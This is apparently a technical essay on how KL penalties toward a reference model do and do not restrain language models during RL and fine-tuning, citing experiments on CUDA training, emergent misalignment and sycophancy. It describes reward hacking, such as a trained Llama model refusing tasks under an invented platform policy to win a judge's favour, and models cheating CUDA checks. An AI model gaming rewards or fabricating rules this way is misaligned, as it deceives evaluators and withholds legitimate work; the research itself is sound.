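*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, on a harder task. The researchers trained QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, to write fast programs for graphics processors in Nvidia's CUDA. The reward depended on whether the program was correct and how fast it ran. They started with a KL weight of zero so that the model could move freely away from its starting point.

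QwQ-32B became unstable after about 40 training steps. It had always begun its reasoning with "Okay," but now it produced openings such as "Okay Amigos" and "Okay Holy crap". About 15 steps after these openings became common, the responses began to turn into repetitive nonsense. Baronio and colleagues tried KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01, which slowed learning without making the model more stable. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the loss handled response length delayed the nonsense until step 100.

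The odd openings are a small example of rare behavior that a light KL penalty does not prevent. At a weight of 0.01, always choosing an opening that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference lowers the objective by only 0.14, while a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage of 1.

The same weight restricts the model much more when the divergence is spread over many tokens. The model's responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. A 10,000-token response that drifts by 0.01 nats per token has a KL of 100 nats, and at a weight of 0.01 that subtracts 1 point from the reward. This may be how the penalty slowed learning, but it doesn't explain why the reward also stopped rising at a weight of 0.001, where the same drift subtracts only 0.1. Baronio and colleagues had little computing time for such comparisons and reported a single training run at that weight, so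 the result could also be due to chance. They did not examine whether the penalty constrained the model most on tokens that the reference gave almost no probability, although CUDA code is rare in training data, making up less than 0.01% of one large collection of source code.

These results suggest that a KL penalty can obstruct a new skill more than a simple exploit. A skill that slightly changes thousands of tokens can accumulate far more KL than an exploit that switches to silence once. No experiment has yet measured the KL of both in the same training run.

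### Whether KL terms explain the scarcity of outlandish exploits

Game-playing agents of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points, and language models seem to do so less. In a forum discussion of why, one writer traced a trend in reinforcement learning algorithms toward smaller changes in action probabilities at each update. The writer argued that a model trained this way is unlikely to do something extreme for reward unless similar actions have already succeeded. They saw this as a useful safety side effect of better algorithms and asked whether it would last.

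One commenter doubted in a reply that KL terms do so much, and thought they work mainly at the level of sentences. In this view, they keep a model from producing gibberish and make its text sound natural, but do little to restrain long-term plans. A model can still write several well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of limit. Most of the algorithms on the writer's list limit how far the policy moves in a single update, whereas an anchor limits its distance from a fixed reference. A limit on each update controls how fast the policy moves, but not how far it ends up from where it started. If each update could raise a token's probability by at most a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1 in 22,026 could become nearly certain after about 55 updates.

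The evidence mostly favors the commenter. The silent teacher developed under a real KL penalty, and its transcripts contained no gibberish for the penalty to catch. Liu and colleagues found similar hacking with and without a penalty in their sweep. Their strangest exploit appeared in runs without a penalty, against a judge that wrote out its reasoning. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about habits, the trained Llama model refused, cited an invented platform policy against writing text, and added a note that the refusal was correct. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used the same strategy. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

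Liu and colleagues did not repeat that run with a KL penalty, which might have prevented the exploit. But the output opens with a polite refusal, which is common for an instruction-following model, and the rest is readable English, so a penalty that mostly catches unnatural text might not have stopped it.

Imitation and sampling better explain why such cases are unusual. A language model starts with human-like behavior, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal which found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest in KL to the starting model. According to Lambert, learning from the model's own samples does this even without a penalty. The hacks in the CUDA experiments fit this pattern. Smaller models copied the reference program or wrapped broken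 code so that it fell back on the standard library, and both tricks are familiar to programmers. Baronio and colleagues blocked them by using automatic checks that gave such programs zero reward and by starting with a more capable model.

### How common KL anchors are in 2026

The standard objective for training against a learned reward model still includes a KL penalty. According to Lambert, the first work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences adjusted the penalty's weight automatically to keep the KL near a target, but developers mostly went back to a small fixed weight. Open-instruct, a public training library, uses 0.05.

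In training on verifiable rewards, by contrast, many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term toward a reference. Lambert's examples include the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes mentioned earlier and TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a command-line terminal. In tests for TMax, a small KL penalty made training collapse less severely but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the penalty's weight to zero. GLM-5's developers said they removed the penalty because the model improved faster without it. Liu and colleagues and Baronio and colleagues also set the weight to zero by default.

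Lambert gives examples of these openly described recipes but no count. They don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do with their own models.

Agent training still uses regularization, but its target has changed. In long sessions with many tool calls, the model that generates the responses can differ slightly from the model that learns from them, for instance because the two run on different software. In the TMax experiments, instability grew once sessions passed ten turns and was absent below five. Newer algorithms therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models. This controls drift between nearby versions of the policy but doesn't limit how far the policy ends up from the reference.

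Developers can still measure the KL divergence from the reference policy when nothing limits it. Lambert shows a training run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with a KL weight of zero. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing. He calls this a healthy shape, and says that practitioners watch the curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

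## Why a budget averaged over training prompts says little about other prompts

The divergence that developers monitor during training is an average over the training prompts. This average can be low even when the divergence is very large on a few of those prompts, and it does not limit the divergence on other prompts.

### What an average allows on a small class of prompts

Write D for the distribution of training prompts and KL(x) for the divergence of the trained policy from the reference on prompt x. A KL budget of B nats requires

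average of KL(x), over prompts x drawn from D ≤ B

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much research on this kind of training as the study of how to spend a "KL budget". The policy doesn't have to spend it evenly. Suppose some class of prompts makes up a share s of D. KL divergence is never negative, so the other prompts cannot offset what the class uses, and

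average KL on the class ≤ B/s

With an average budget of 0.1 nats, a class that makes up 1% of the prompts can have a divergence of 10 nats if the policy matches the reference on all other prompts. As calculated earlier, 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,026 behavior certain. Under the same condition, a class that makes up 0.1% of the prompts can have a divergence of 100 nats, which rules out very little.

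Pinsker's inequality, applied to each prompt and then averaged, shows that under a budget of B, a behavior's overall rate on the training prompts can change by at most √(B/2), or 22 percentage points for B = 0.1. But a policy that adopts a bad behavior on every prompt in a class making up 1% of the training prompts raises the overall rate by only one point.

### Why a fixed penalty has less slack

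A fixed KL penalty doesn't let the policy save divergence on one prompt and use it on another. Zhao states the theorem about the best penalized policy for a single fixed prompt, so the optimum on each prompt is independent of the rest. On any training prompt, the policy could copy the reference, with a KL of zero. The best policy must do at least as well as that, so β · KL(x) cannot exceed the expected reward it gains on that prompt. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, then

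KL(x) ≤ R/β on every training prompt

The limit on the KL divergence at a single prompt is the same however rare the prompt is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, though the best policy's divergence can reach only about 6.7 nats.

Suppose that all responses score the same on 99% of the training prompts, and that on the other 1%, a behavior the reference policy shows once in 10,000 responses scores one point higher than the alternatives. Always showing the behavior on those prompts requires a KL of 9.2 nats there, or 0.092 nats averaged over all training prompts, so an average budget of 0.1 nats allows it. Under a fixed penalty with β = 1, the best policy raises the behavior's rate on those prompts only from 0.01% to 0.027%, regardless of how little KL the other prompts use.

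Software that adjusts β to reach a KL target lets low divergence on some prompts make room for high divergence on others, because it lowers β whenever the average is below the target. *ARES* (2025) describes such a budget, which it tracks with a moving average of the measured KL. A moving average also pools batches from different training steps, so batches with low divergence can offset a few with high divergence.

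The limit of R/β assumes a bounded reward and a policy that can choose its responses to each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. For the best policy it can represent, comparison with the reference shows only that the average KL is at most the average gain in reward divided by β, so the B/s calculation applies again. Large networks can probably treat most training prompts separately enough to come close to the individual limits, but no theorem guarantees it.

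### The maximum and the average in trust-region methods

The choice between limiting the maximum KL and limiting the average came up in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They limited the KL between the policy before and after each update, so the reference policy changed during training. They also put the old policy first in the KL, while an anchor puts the policy being trained first.

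Trust Region Policy Optimization (Schulman et al., 2015) bases its theory on the maximum KL over all states, where a state is the agent's current situation and corresponds to a prompt. The paper proves that the expected return, the agent's total reward with later rewards discounted, never falls if each update maximizes an estimate of the return minus a constant times this maximum. The constant is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. For γ = 0.99 it is 39,600ε, which would make each update tiny. A hard limit on the maximum allows larger updates but requires a separate constraint for every state, which the paper calls impractical. Its algorithm limits the average instead, and in the paper's experiments this performed about as well as limiting the maximum.

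Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) later proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that limiting the average KL is enough to bound the loss of return. If the average KL is at most δ, an update can lower the return by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest expected advantage or disadvantage in any single state, measured against the old policy. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400 times ε. The guarantee is weak if the new policy does something disastrous in even one rarely visited state, because that makes ε large.

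These results justify using an average if the goal is to improve average return. A developer who wants to rule out a particular harm on any prompt needs the maximum over prompts, which language-model training still doesn't use. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, replace the maximum with a batch average "for tractability". They derive their method from a constraint on each prompt, which matches the batch constraint exactly only if the batch has one prompt.

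They also sampled eight responses to each prompt and compared the policy's probabilities for the correct ones with those of its previous version. The probabilities changed most on hard prompts, where few of the eight responses were correct. This is change within an update rather than distance from a fixed reference, but it suggests that an averaged KL is unlikely to be spread evenly over the training set.

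### When deployment changes the mix of prompts

Suppose that no prompt is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training. Each KL(x) then counts at most C times as much in the deployment average, so

average KL in deployment ≤ C · B

For example, medical emergencies might make up one in 1,000 training prompts but one in 20 of the prompts on a hospital's website. C is then 50 if no other kind of prompt becomes more frequent by a larger factor, so a budget of 0.1 nats allows an average KL of up to 5 nats on the website. A policy that used its whole budget on emergencies would reach this limit, with a KL of 100 nats on each one.

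For a prompt that never appears in training, C is infinite and the bound sets no limit. Taken literally, this applies to almost everything users type, since few people send exactly the same text. To use the bound, a developer has to group prompts into classes and assume that the policy diverges about as much on new members of a class as on those in training. If that assumption is wrong, the bound can fail.

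If the new prompts are random draws from the same source as the training prompts, statistics can support the assumption that the budget also holds on them. Tang and colleagues prove bounds for this case that separate the errors caused by too few prompts, too few responses per prompt and too few human preference labels. A simpler check is to measure the KL on held-out prompts. Suppose it averages 0.1 nats over 10,000 of them, with each prompt's value capped at 10 nats. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives 95% confidence that the true capped average is below about 0.22 nats.

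Even this check can miss rare classes. A class that makes up one in 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. The cap also hides how far the policy has moved on the prompts where it diverges most.

### How training changes responses to unseen prompts

The reward and the penalty don't act directly on prompts outside the training set, so responses to those prompts change only because all prompts share the same weights. To a first approximation, an update changes the response to a new prompt in proportion to the overlap between the gradient for that response and the gradient for the response that training reinforced.

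A model with one shared weight shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the behavior is withdrawing a correct objection when a user pushes back, and f(x) measures how insistent the user is in prompt x. The model is

log odds of the behavior on x = ln(1/99) + w · f(x)

The reference policy has w = 0, so it withdraws the objection 1% of the time on every prompt. All the training prompts have f = 1, and withdrawing scores slightly better on them, perhaps because raters like agreeable replies to mild disagreement. Training raises the rate on these prompts to 5%, which multiplies the odds by 5.21 and gives w = 1.65. The KL on the training prompts is 0.041 nats.

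| Insistence f | Rate of the behavior after training | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 (training prompts) | 5% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 59% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 97% | 4.4 |

When the user is three times as insistent (f = 3), the odds that the policy gives in are multiplied by 5.21³, or about 141, and it gives in 59% of the time. The KL on these prompts is about 49 times the value the developer measured. By the odds formula, the log-odds increase of 1.65 on the training prompts equals the reward advantage divided by β. At f = 3 the increase is three times as large, so the policy behaves as if it had trained on those prompts with the same reward advantage and a third of the penalty.

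The penalty would help if it applied to very insistent prompts. Suppose 1% of the training prompts had f = 3, and giving in did not change the proxy reward on them. The best value of w would fall to about 1.08. The policy would then give in on about a fifth of the very insistent prompts instead of 59%, and on 2.9% of the mild ones instead of 5%. A small share of prompts has this much influence because the KL rises so steeply on them.

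The example depends on the log odds rising linearly far beyond the training prompts, which need not happen in real networks. Real networks also have many features, and an update can push a behavior up through one and down through another. So the example shows that a large change elsewhere is possible despite a low KL in training, but not how often this happens. Researchers have measured real cases, including some where narrow training led to bad behavior on unrelated prompts.

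Replacing the average with a separate limit on each training example doesn't necessarily help with other examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares the two kinds of constraint in supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, a Llama-7B model was trained on safety preferences. With per-example constraints, it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 5% more of the training pairs, but the distributions of test losses were almost identical. These constraints applied to how the model ranked responses, not to its KL from a reference, but a KL limit on individual prompts faces the same obstacle.

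### Situations the policy creates for itself

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so the policy influences which prompts it receives. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the next reply to stored conversations, and the user is angry in 0.5% of them. If the trained model's new style makes 10% of real users angry, this situation is 20 times as common as in training. If no other situation's share grows by more, a budget of 0.1 nats averaged over training prompts allows an average of up to 2 nats in real use. The developer can't calculate C, the largest such increase, from the training set, because it depends on the policy that training produces.

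Small departures also add up. If each turn has a 2% chance of taking the conversation somewhere unlike anything in the stored data, 64% of conversations will do so within 50 turns. Schulman and colleagues estimate the effect of an update using the states that the old policy visits, and the error from ignoring the new policy's states grows with the length of the task. The factor of (1 − γ)² in the trust-region bounds reflects this accumulation.

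Training on whole conversations removes part of the problem, since the KL then covers situations the policy produces. The experiment with the silent teacher did this, so the KL included what the teacher did after its own silences. But Mixtral played the student, and a human student might respond to silence in ways that Mixtral never did. The chats were also at most 512 tokens long, so the training didn't cover anything after that point.

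Cohen and colleagues' formal constraint limits the maximum KL over everything the agent could observe, so it covers rare situations as strictly as common ones. Suppose a policy copies the reference unless the user types a certain phrase, which happens in one conversation in 1,000, and then always does something that the reference does once in 22,026 times. Its average KL is 0.01 nats, but its maximum KL is 10 nats. Practical training can't calculate this maximum because it samples only some of the things users might say.

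In their experiment, the software enforced the KL budget at every token. This requires only the two models' probabilities for the current text, so it also works on text not seen in training. An ordinary KL penalty acts only through training updates, so it can't enforce a budget after training ends. Enforcing the budget in deployment requires running the reference alongside the agent, which took little extra compute here because the agent was a single layer on top of Mixtral. A policy with its own full set of weights would require running a second model of about the same size.

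### When unseen prompts stay close to the reference

In the one-weight model, the KL on a new prompt is no higher than on the training prompts if the user is no more insistent. Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that a new prompt is safest when it resembles the training prompts in the features to which training changed the model's response. A varied training set helps because more new prompts fall within its range.

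Rewordings of the training prompts are the easiest kind of unseen prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained by supervised fine-tuning with one fixed instruction became too dependent on its exact wording. Adding a KL term toward the original model improved its scores on reworded instructions but didn't help it solve harder problems. That required training on more varied instructions and on examples with written-out reasoning.

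Some evidence also links a low KL on one task to small changes on very different ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left those scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. A curve fitted to the KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much the other scores fell. In a small image-classification network, which they could train to completion, such a curve explained 96%.

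They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the starting model. To test this, they trained the image network with supervised learning on the set of correct labels closest in KL to the starting model. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but with a weaker link between forgetting and KL. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and lost accuracy was 0.52. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions produced a KL of only 3.0 nats but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 14.0 points. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL of 34.9 nats in the same model but lowered accuracy on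 other tasks by only 0.9 points. KL on the training task therefore doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses on other tasks.

They also compared reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.05 and with none. The loss on other tasks was similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They therefore credit training on the model's own samples, rather than the penalty, with protecting the other abilities. But in a simulation with simple probability distributions, the method that stands in for reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from the starting point.

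Both studies put the starting model first in the KL, which makes it more sensitive to dropped behavior than to new behavior. This suits research on forgetting, but new behavior often matters more for a safety argument. Average accuracy can also miss such behavior. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tasks, but if the rate of a harmful response rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average would fall by less than a point.

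## Measured behavior on prompts outside training

In the one-weight model, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.041 nats on its training prompts behaved very differently on other prompts. Training has also changed how real language models behave on prompts outside the training set, both in a commercial product and in experiments that train a model on one narrow subject and test it on others. Some of these experiments include a KL penalty, so they also show how much a penalty on one set of prompts restrains behavior on the rest.

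### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI traced the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality added a prompt with instructions to use playful language, and the reward OpenAI used to train its models to follow this prompt unintentionally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward was higher for responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other responses to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses.

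OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean equal increases in log odds. In the one-weight model, this would happen if f had the same value with and without the prompt. These words presumably stayed rarer in ordinary responses because they started out rarer there.

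Reused model outputs were a second cause in later models. OpenAI used them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The reused examples could explain the entire increase, so the comparison during training is better evidence that a reward on some prompts changed behavior on others.

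OpenAI doesn't report whether the training included a KL penalty, so the case does not test an anchor. A penalty might not have made much difference, because a rise from one response in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds only 0.0014 nats (calculated earlier), even on prompts where the developers compute the divergence. OpenAI found the problem by counting words after users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. It then removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

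### Emergent misalignment

Goblins are harmless, but harmful behavior can spread in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of self-harm and racist and sexist views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

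Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with no KL anchor to keep the model near its starting point, so their result shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread without one. They found the effect most reliably in large models such as GPT-4o, but later researchers produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their four datasets were the insecure code and bad advice on legal, medical and security questions. Each had 6,000 harmful answers, written so that the harm was not obvious, and 6,000 harmless ones. As a control, they trained a second model on the harmless answers, which changes the model's subject matter and style without teaching it anything harmful.

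Each model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, with each question asked in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. After training on bad legal, medical or security advice, the rate was between 20% and 26%, while the controls stayed at or below 0.33%. The increase therefore came from the harmful examples, not from fine-tuning on those subjects alone. Training on insecure code had a much weaker effect in this small model, raising the rate to 4.0%, compared with 1.3% after training on secure code.

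The models trained on bad legal and security advice gave misaligned answers more often on unrelated questions than on legal and security questions. This is partly because many of their answers on the training subject were incoherent, and the scoring didn't count incoherent answers as misaligned. Still, the result shows that the models did not learn a rule limited to the subject they had seen. Kaczér and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Soligo and others, who found that making a model generally misaligned can take a smaller change to its weights than making it misaligned on only one subject.

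### Different KL weights and new questions

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports what happens when the strength of an anchor varies, which neither case above shows. The experiment used Llama-3.1 and a learned reward model. Its questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The researchers trained one model toward each side of each of six value pairs, which gave twelve runs per setting.

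They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on 1,536 others. More than half of the test questions were about work or family, topics they had left out of training. Because they trained toward both sides of every pair, a model that had learned nothing would choose the trained side 50% of the time on average. They report the inverse of the penalty's weight, which is converted to β in the table.

| KL weight β | Test questions on which the model preferred the trained side | Probability on the two answer letters |
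|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 0.41 |

The penalty on training questions clearly affected the answers to new ones. The odds formula explains the abrupt rise. The reward model usually scored the trained side 0.1 to 0.5 points higher, and a gap of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by about 3.3 million at β = 0.02.

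At β = 0.1 and above, however, the models mostly stayed on the side they had favored before training, so a penalty heavy enough to prevent a shift on new questions also prevented the shift that training was meant to produce. This supports a limited case for anchors, that a heavy KL penalty holds the model in place on both the training questions and new questions that closely resemble them.

Small errors in the reward also carried over to new questions. In one variant, the researchers flipped 45% of the preference labels at random, as if raters were almost evenly split. The reward model then scored the two sides within about 0.01 points of each other. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,026, and the trained side won on 70% of the test questions.

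The last column of the table shows a change that the penalty did not measure. Before training, the model put more than 90% of its probability on the letters A and B when asked to choose between them. After training at β = 0.1, it put 13% on them. During training, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one and computed both the reward and the KL divergence from the rescaled numbers, so the total probability of the two answers had no direct effect on either. Even on the training questions, the model could therefore give most of its probability to other text at a measured KL divergence of zero.

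The percentages are also less reliable because many of them compare two small probabilities. Among the runs that kept at least half of their probability on the letters, the trained side was more probable on at least 97% of the questions at β = 0.02 and below.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models to respond in their own words, without the multiple-choice options used in training. A language model rated each response on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. The average was 4.42 at β = 0.2, 5.50 at β = 0.02 and 6.16 at β = 0.001, so the trained values carried over to open-ended answers.

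The penalty did not protect the models' ability to argue for either side on request. The original model scored 6.28 on this, where 7 means it followed the instruction completely. By the end of training, every setting had fallen to between 4.3 and 5.5, and two of the heaviest penalties gave the lowest scores. Scores fell further the longer the models trained. Each setting had only one run per side, so the order of the settings may be partly chance, but there is no sign that a heavier penalty would have preserved the ability.

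### A penalty on the fine-tuning data

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty applied only to the harmful training examples prevents emergent misalignment. Their loss was the usual supervised loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models on the same text. The supervised loss is −ln q when the model gives the next token of the example a probability of q. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with and without the penalty.

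| Harmful training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Questions on the training subject, no penalty | Questions on the training subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

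The penalty cut misaligned answers on unrelated questions by 90% to 92%, although the training data contained no such questions. It also made the models much more coherent. When the training data was bad legal advice, for example, incoherent answers on unrelated questions fell from 22.7% to 2.3%. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

This is strong evidence that a KL penalty on training prompts also affects behavior on other prompts. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a penalty on legal questions can limit how much its behavior changes on other prompts. The second argument is only that the training objective does not guarantee this.

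Even with the penalty, models trained on legal or security advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 25 times as often as the original model. The penalty also weakened the narrow behavior, cutting misaligned answers on the training subject by between 31% and 62%. This is a drawback because the bad advice in these experiments stands in for any new behavior that a customer might want to teach.

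In the one-weight model, a penalty that reduces w reduces the rise in log odds by the same percentage on every prompt. The results for security advice fit this well, with reductions of 45% on security questions and 47% on unrelated ones. But for medical advice the reductions were 11% on medical questions and 48% on unrelated ones, and for code they were 32% and 61%. A single shared weight cannot explain the larger reductions on unrelated questions. All these figures are rough, because each comes from a single run and the starting rates are close to zero.

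Kaczér and colleagues then checked whether the penalty interferes with harmless learning. They wrote arithmetic problems with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On problems with the usual symbols, the model with the penalty did as well as the others.

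The size of the penalty alone doesn't obviously explain a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token under the new rules a probability of one in a billion. If the software averages both parts of the loss over the same tokens, the best compromise at a penalty weight of 0.1 raises that probability to about 48%, so a single such token would not reduce accuracy to zero. But if an answer contained five equally unlikely tokens, the model would get all five right less than 3% of the time. The training run may also have stopped before it reached the best compromise.

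The penalty caused no such problem on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.6%. The correct answers were phrases from the text, so the original model may already have assigned them fairly high probability, whereas the swapped symbols required answers that contradicted what the model had learned.

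A simpler method, with no KL penalty, limited the spread of misalignment about as well. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples, about 270, to the harmful data. This cut misaligned answers on unrelated questions by 78% to 95% and left the narrow behavior almost unchanged, but the models gave many more incoherent answers than those trained with the penalty. Choosing the examples with the lowest probability under a misaligned model relative to an aligned one, and leaving out refusals, raised the average reduction to 94%.

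### A penalty on separate prompts

A developer can also compute the KL divergence on prompts unrelated to the new task. The model is then free to change on the task, and the penalty acts directly on the behavior the developer wants to preserve. The weakness is that someone has to choose those prompts in advance.

In 2025, five researchers compared seven such methods in a post on an online forum. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to other questions. They wanted a model that gives bad advice on medical questions and behaves normally elsewhere. A KL penalty on the 300 examples gave a better trade-off between these goals than more elaborate methods, including one that restricted the model's internal activations and one that removed the part of each update that conflicted with the examples. Longer training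 with the penalty improved the trade-off further.

Adding the 300 examples to the training data did not prevent the misalignment unless they were weighted so heavily that the model became worse at the task. The researchers think the model learned the particular patterns of the added answers, whereas the KL penalty kept its whole distribution of responses close to the original model's. They also acknowledged that some of the "good" answers were not very good, since the dataset had labeled them only as better than an alternative. This weakens the comparison, because the KL penalty depends much less on the quality of the stored answers.

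The result seems to conflict with that of Kaczér and colleagues, who succeeded with about the same number of added examples, perhaps because their examples covered a wide range of subjects. In the forum study, too, mixing a more varied set of safety examples into the training data worked better than mixing in the original 300.

In a second test, the same researchers trained a Google Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The training data therefore contained no flattery, but it also never showed the model disagreeing with a user.

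The model became better at these problems and at a related kind of arithmetic. It also confirmed users' wrong answers more often, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The increase occurred on the training subject, other mathematics, and questions about capital cities and medicine, and was larger in mathematics.

To prevent the flattery, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects a user who gives the wrong capital of a country. The protection was weaker on subjects further from the examples, and only examples about greatest common divisors reduced the flattery on questions about that subject. The researchers call the link between distance and weaker protection anecdotal, and the results varied widely between runs.

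Something similar happened in a simpler experiment without a KL penalty. The model first learned a rule for assigning colors to points, where each question also included a word from one of seven categories. When the colors were then reversed for one category, accuracy on all the others fell to zero. After training examples were added for one word from another category, the model got that word right but improved little elsewhere. With five words from that category, it also improved on categories that the examples did not include.

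This suggests that each anchor prompt protects the prompts similar to it, and that a varied set protects more. In the one-weight model, adding very insistent prompts to the training set protected all prompts because it lowered the weight they shared. In a real network, a prompt about capital cities may not use the features that changed during the arithmetic training, so a penalty on that prompt would not correct those changes.

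Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, compared applying a KL penalty to the training data with applying it to separate prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad legal advice and scored the alignment of its answers to general questions from 0 to 100. The average score was 47.5 without any safeguard, 66.5 with the penalty on the training data, and 68.8 with the penalty on separate examples about subjects such as parenting and cybersecurity. The two penalties also had nearly the same effect on the narrow behavior, so moving the penalty to separate prompts made little difference in this experiment.

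Both scores are well short of full protection, whereas Kaczér and colleagues' penalty removed more than nine tenths of the misaligned answers. The two studies are hard to compare because one reports an average score and the other a share of very bad answers. Their penalties also differed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues put the original model first in the KL divergence, which penalizes new behavior less than the usual order. If the original model gave a response once in a million times and the trained model gives it 5% of the time, the divergence is about 0.05 nats in their order and 0.49 in the usual one. Their penalty weight of 50 makes up for some of this difference.

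Even when a KL penalty works, its effect may not last. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and others also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty on separate data, but that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty. This matters for developers who train a model in several stages and use an anchor in only some of them.

### Template tokens as a carrier

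These experiments do not explain why training on legal advice affects the response to a question about boredom. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that text shared by every prompt is part of the reason. Software wraps a user's question in a template before the language model receives it. The part before the question contains markers and usually a standard system prompt, such as a sentence stating the model's name. The part after the question contains markers for the start of the model's answer.

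In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to learn to predict the bad advice, but nothing specifies which part of the prompt should trigger it. The model can reduce the training loss by associating the advice with either legal questions or the template. If it uses the template, the bad advice also appears on every other subject, because the template is in every prompt.

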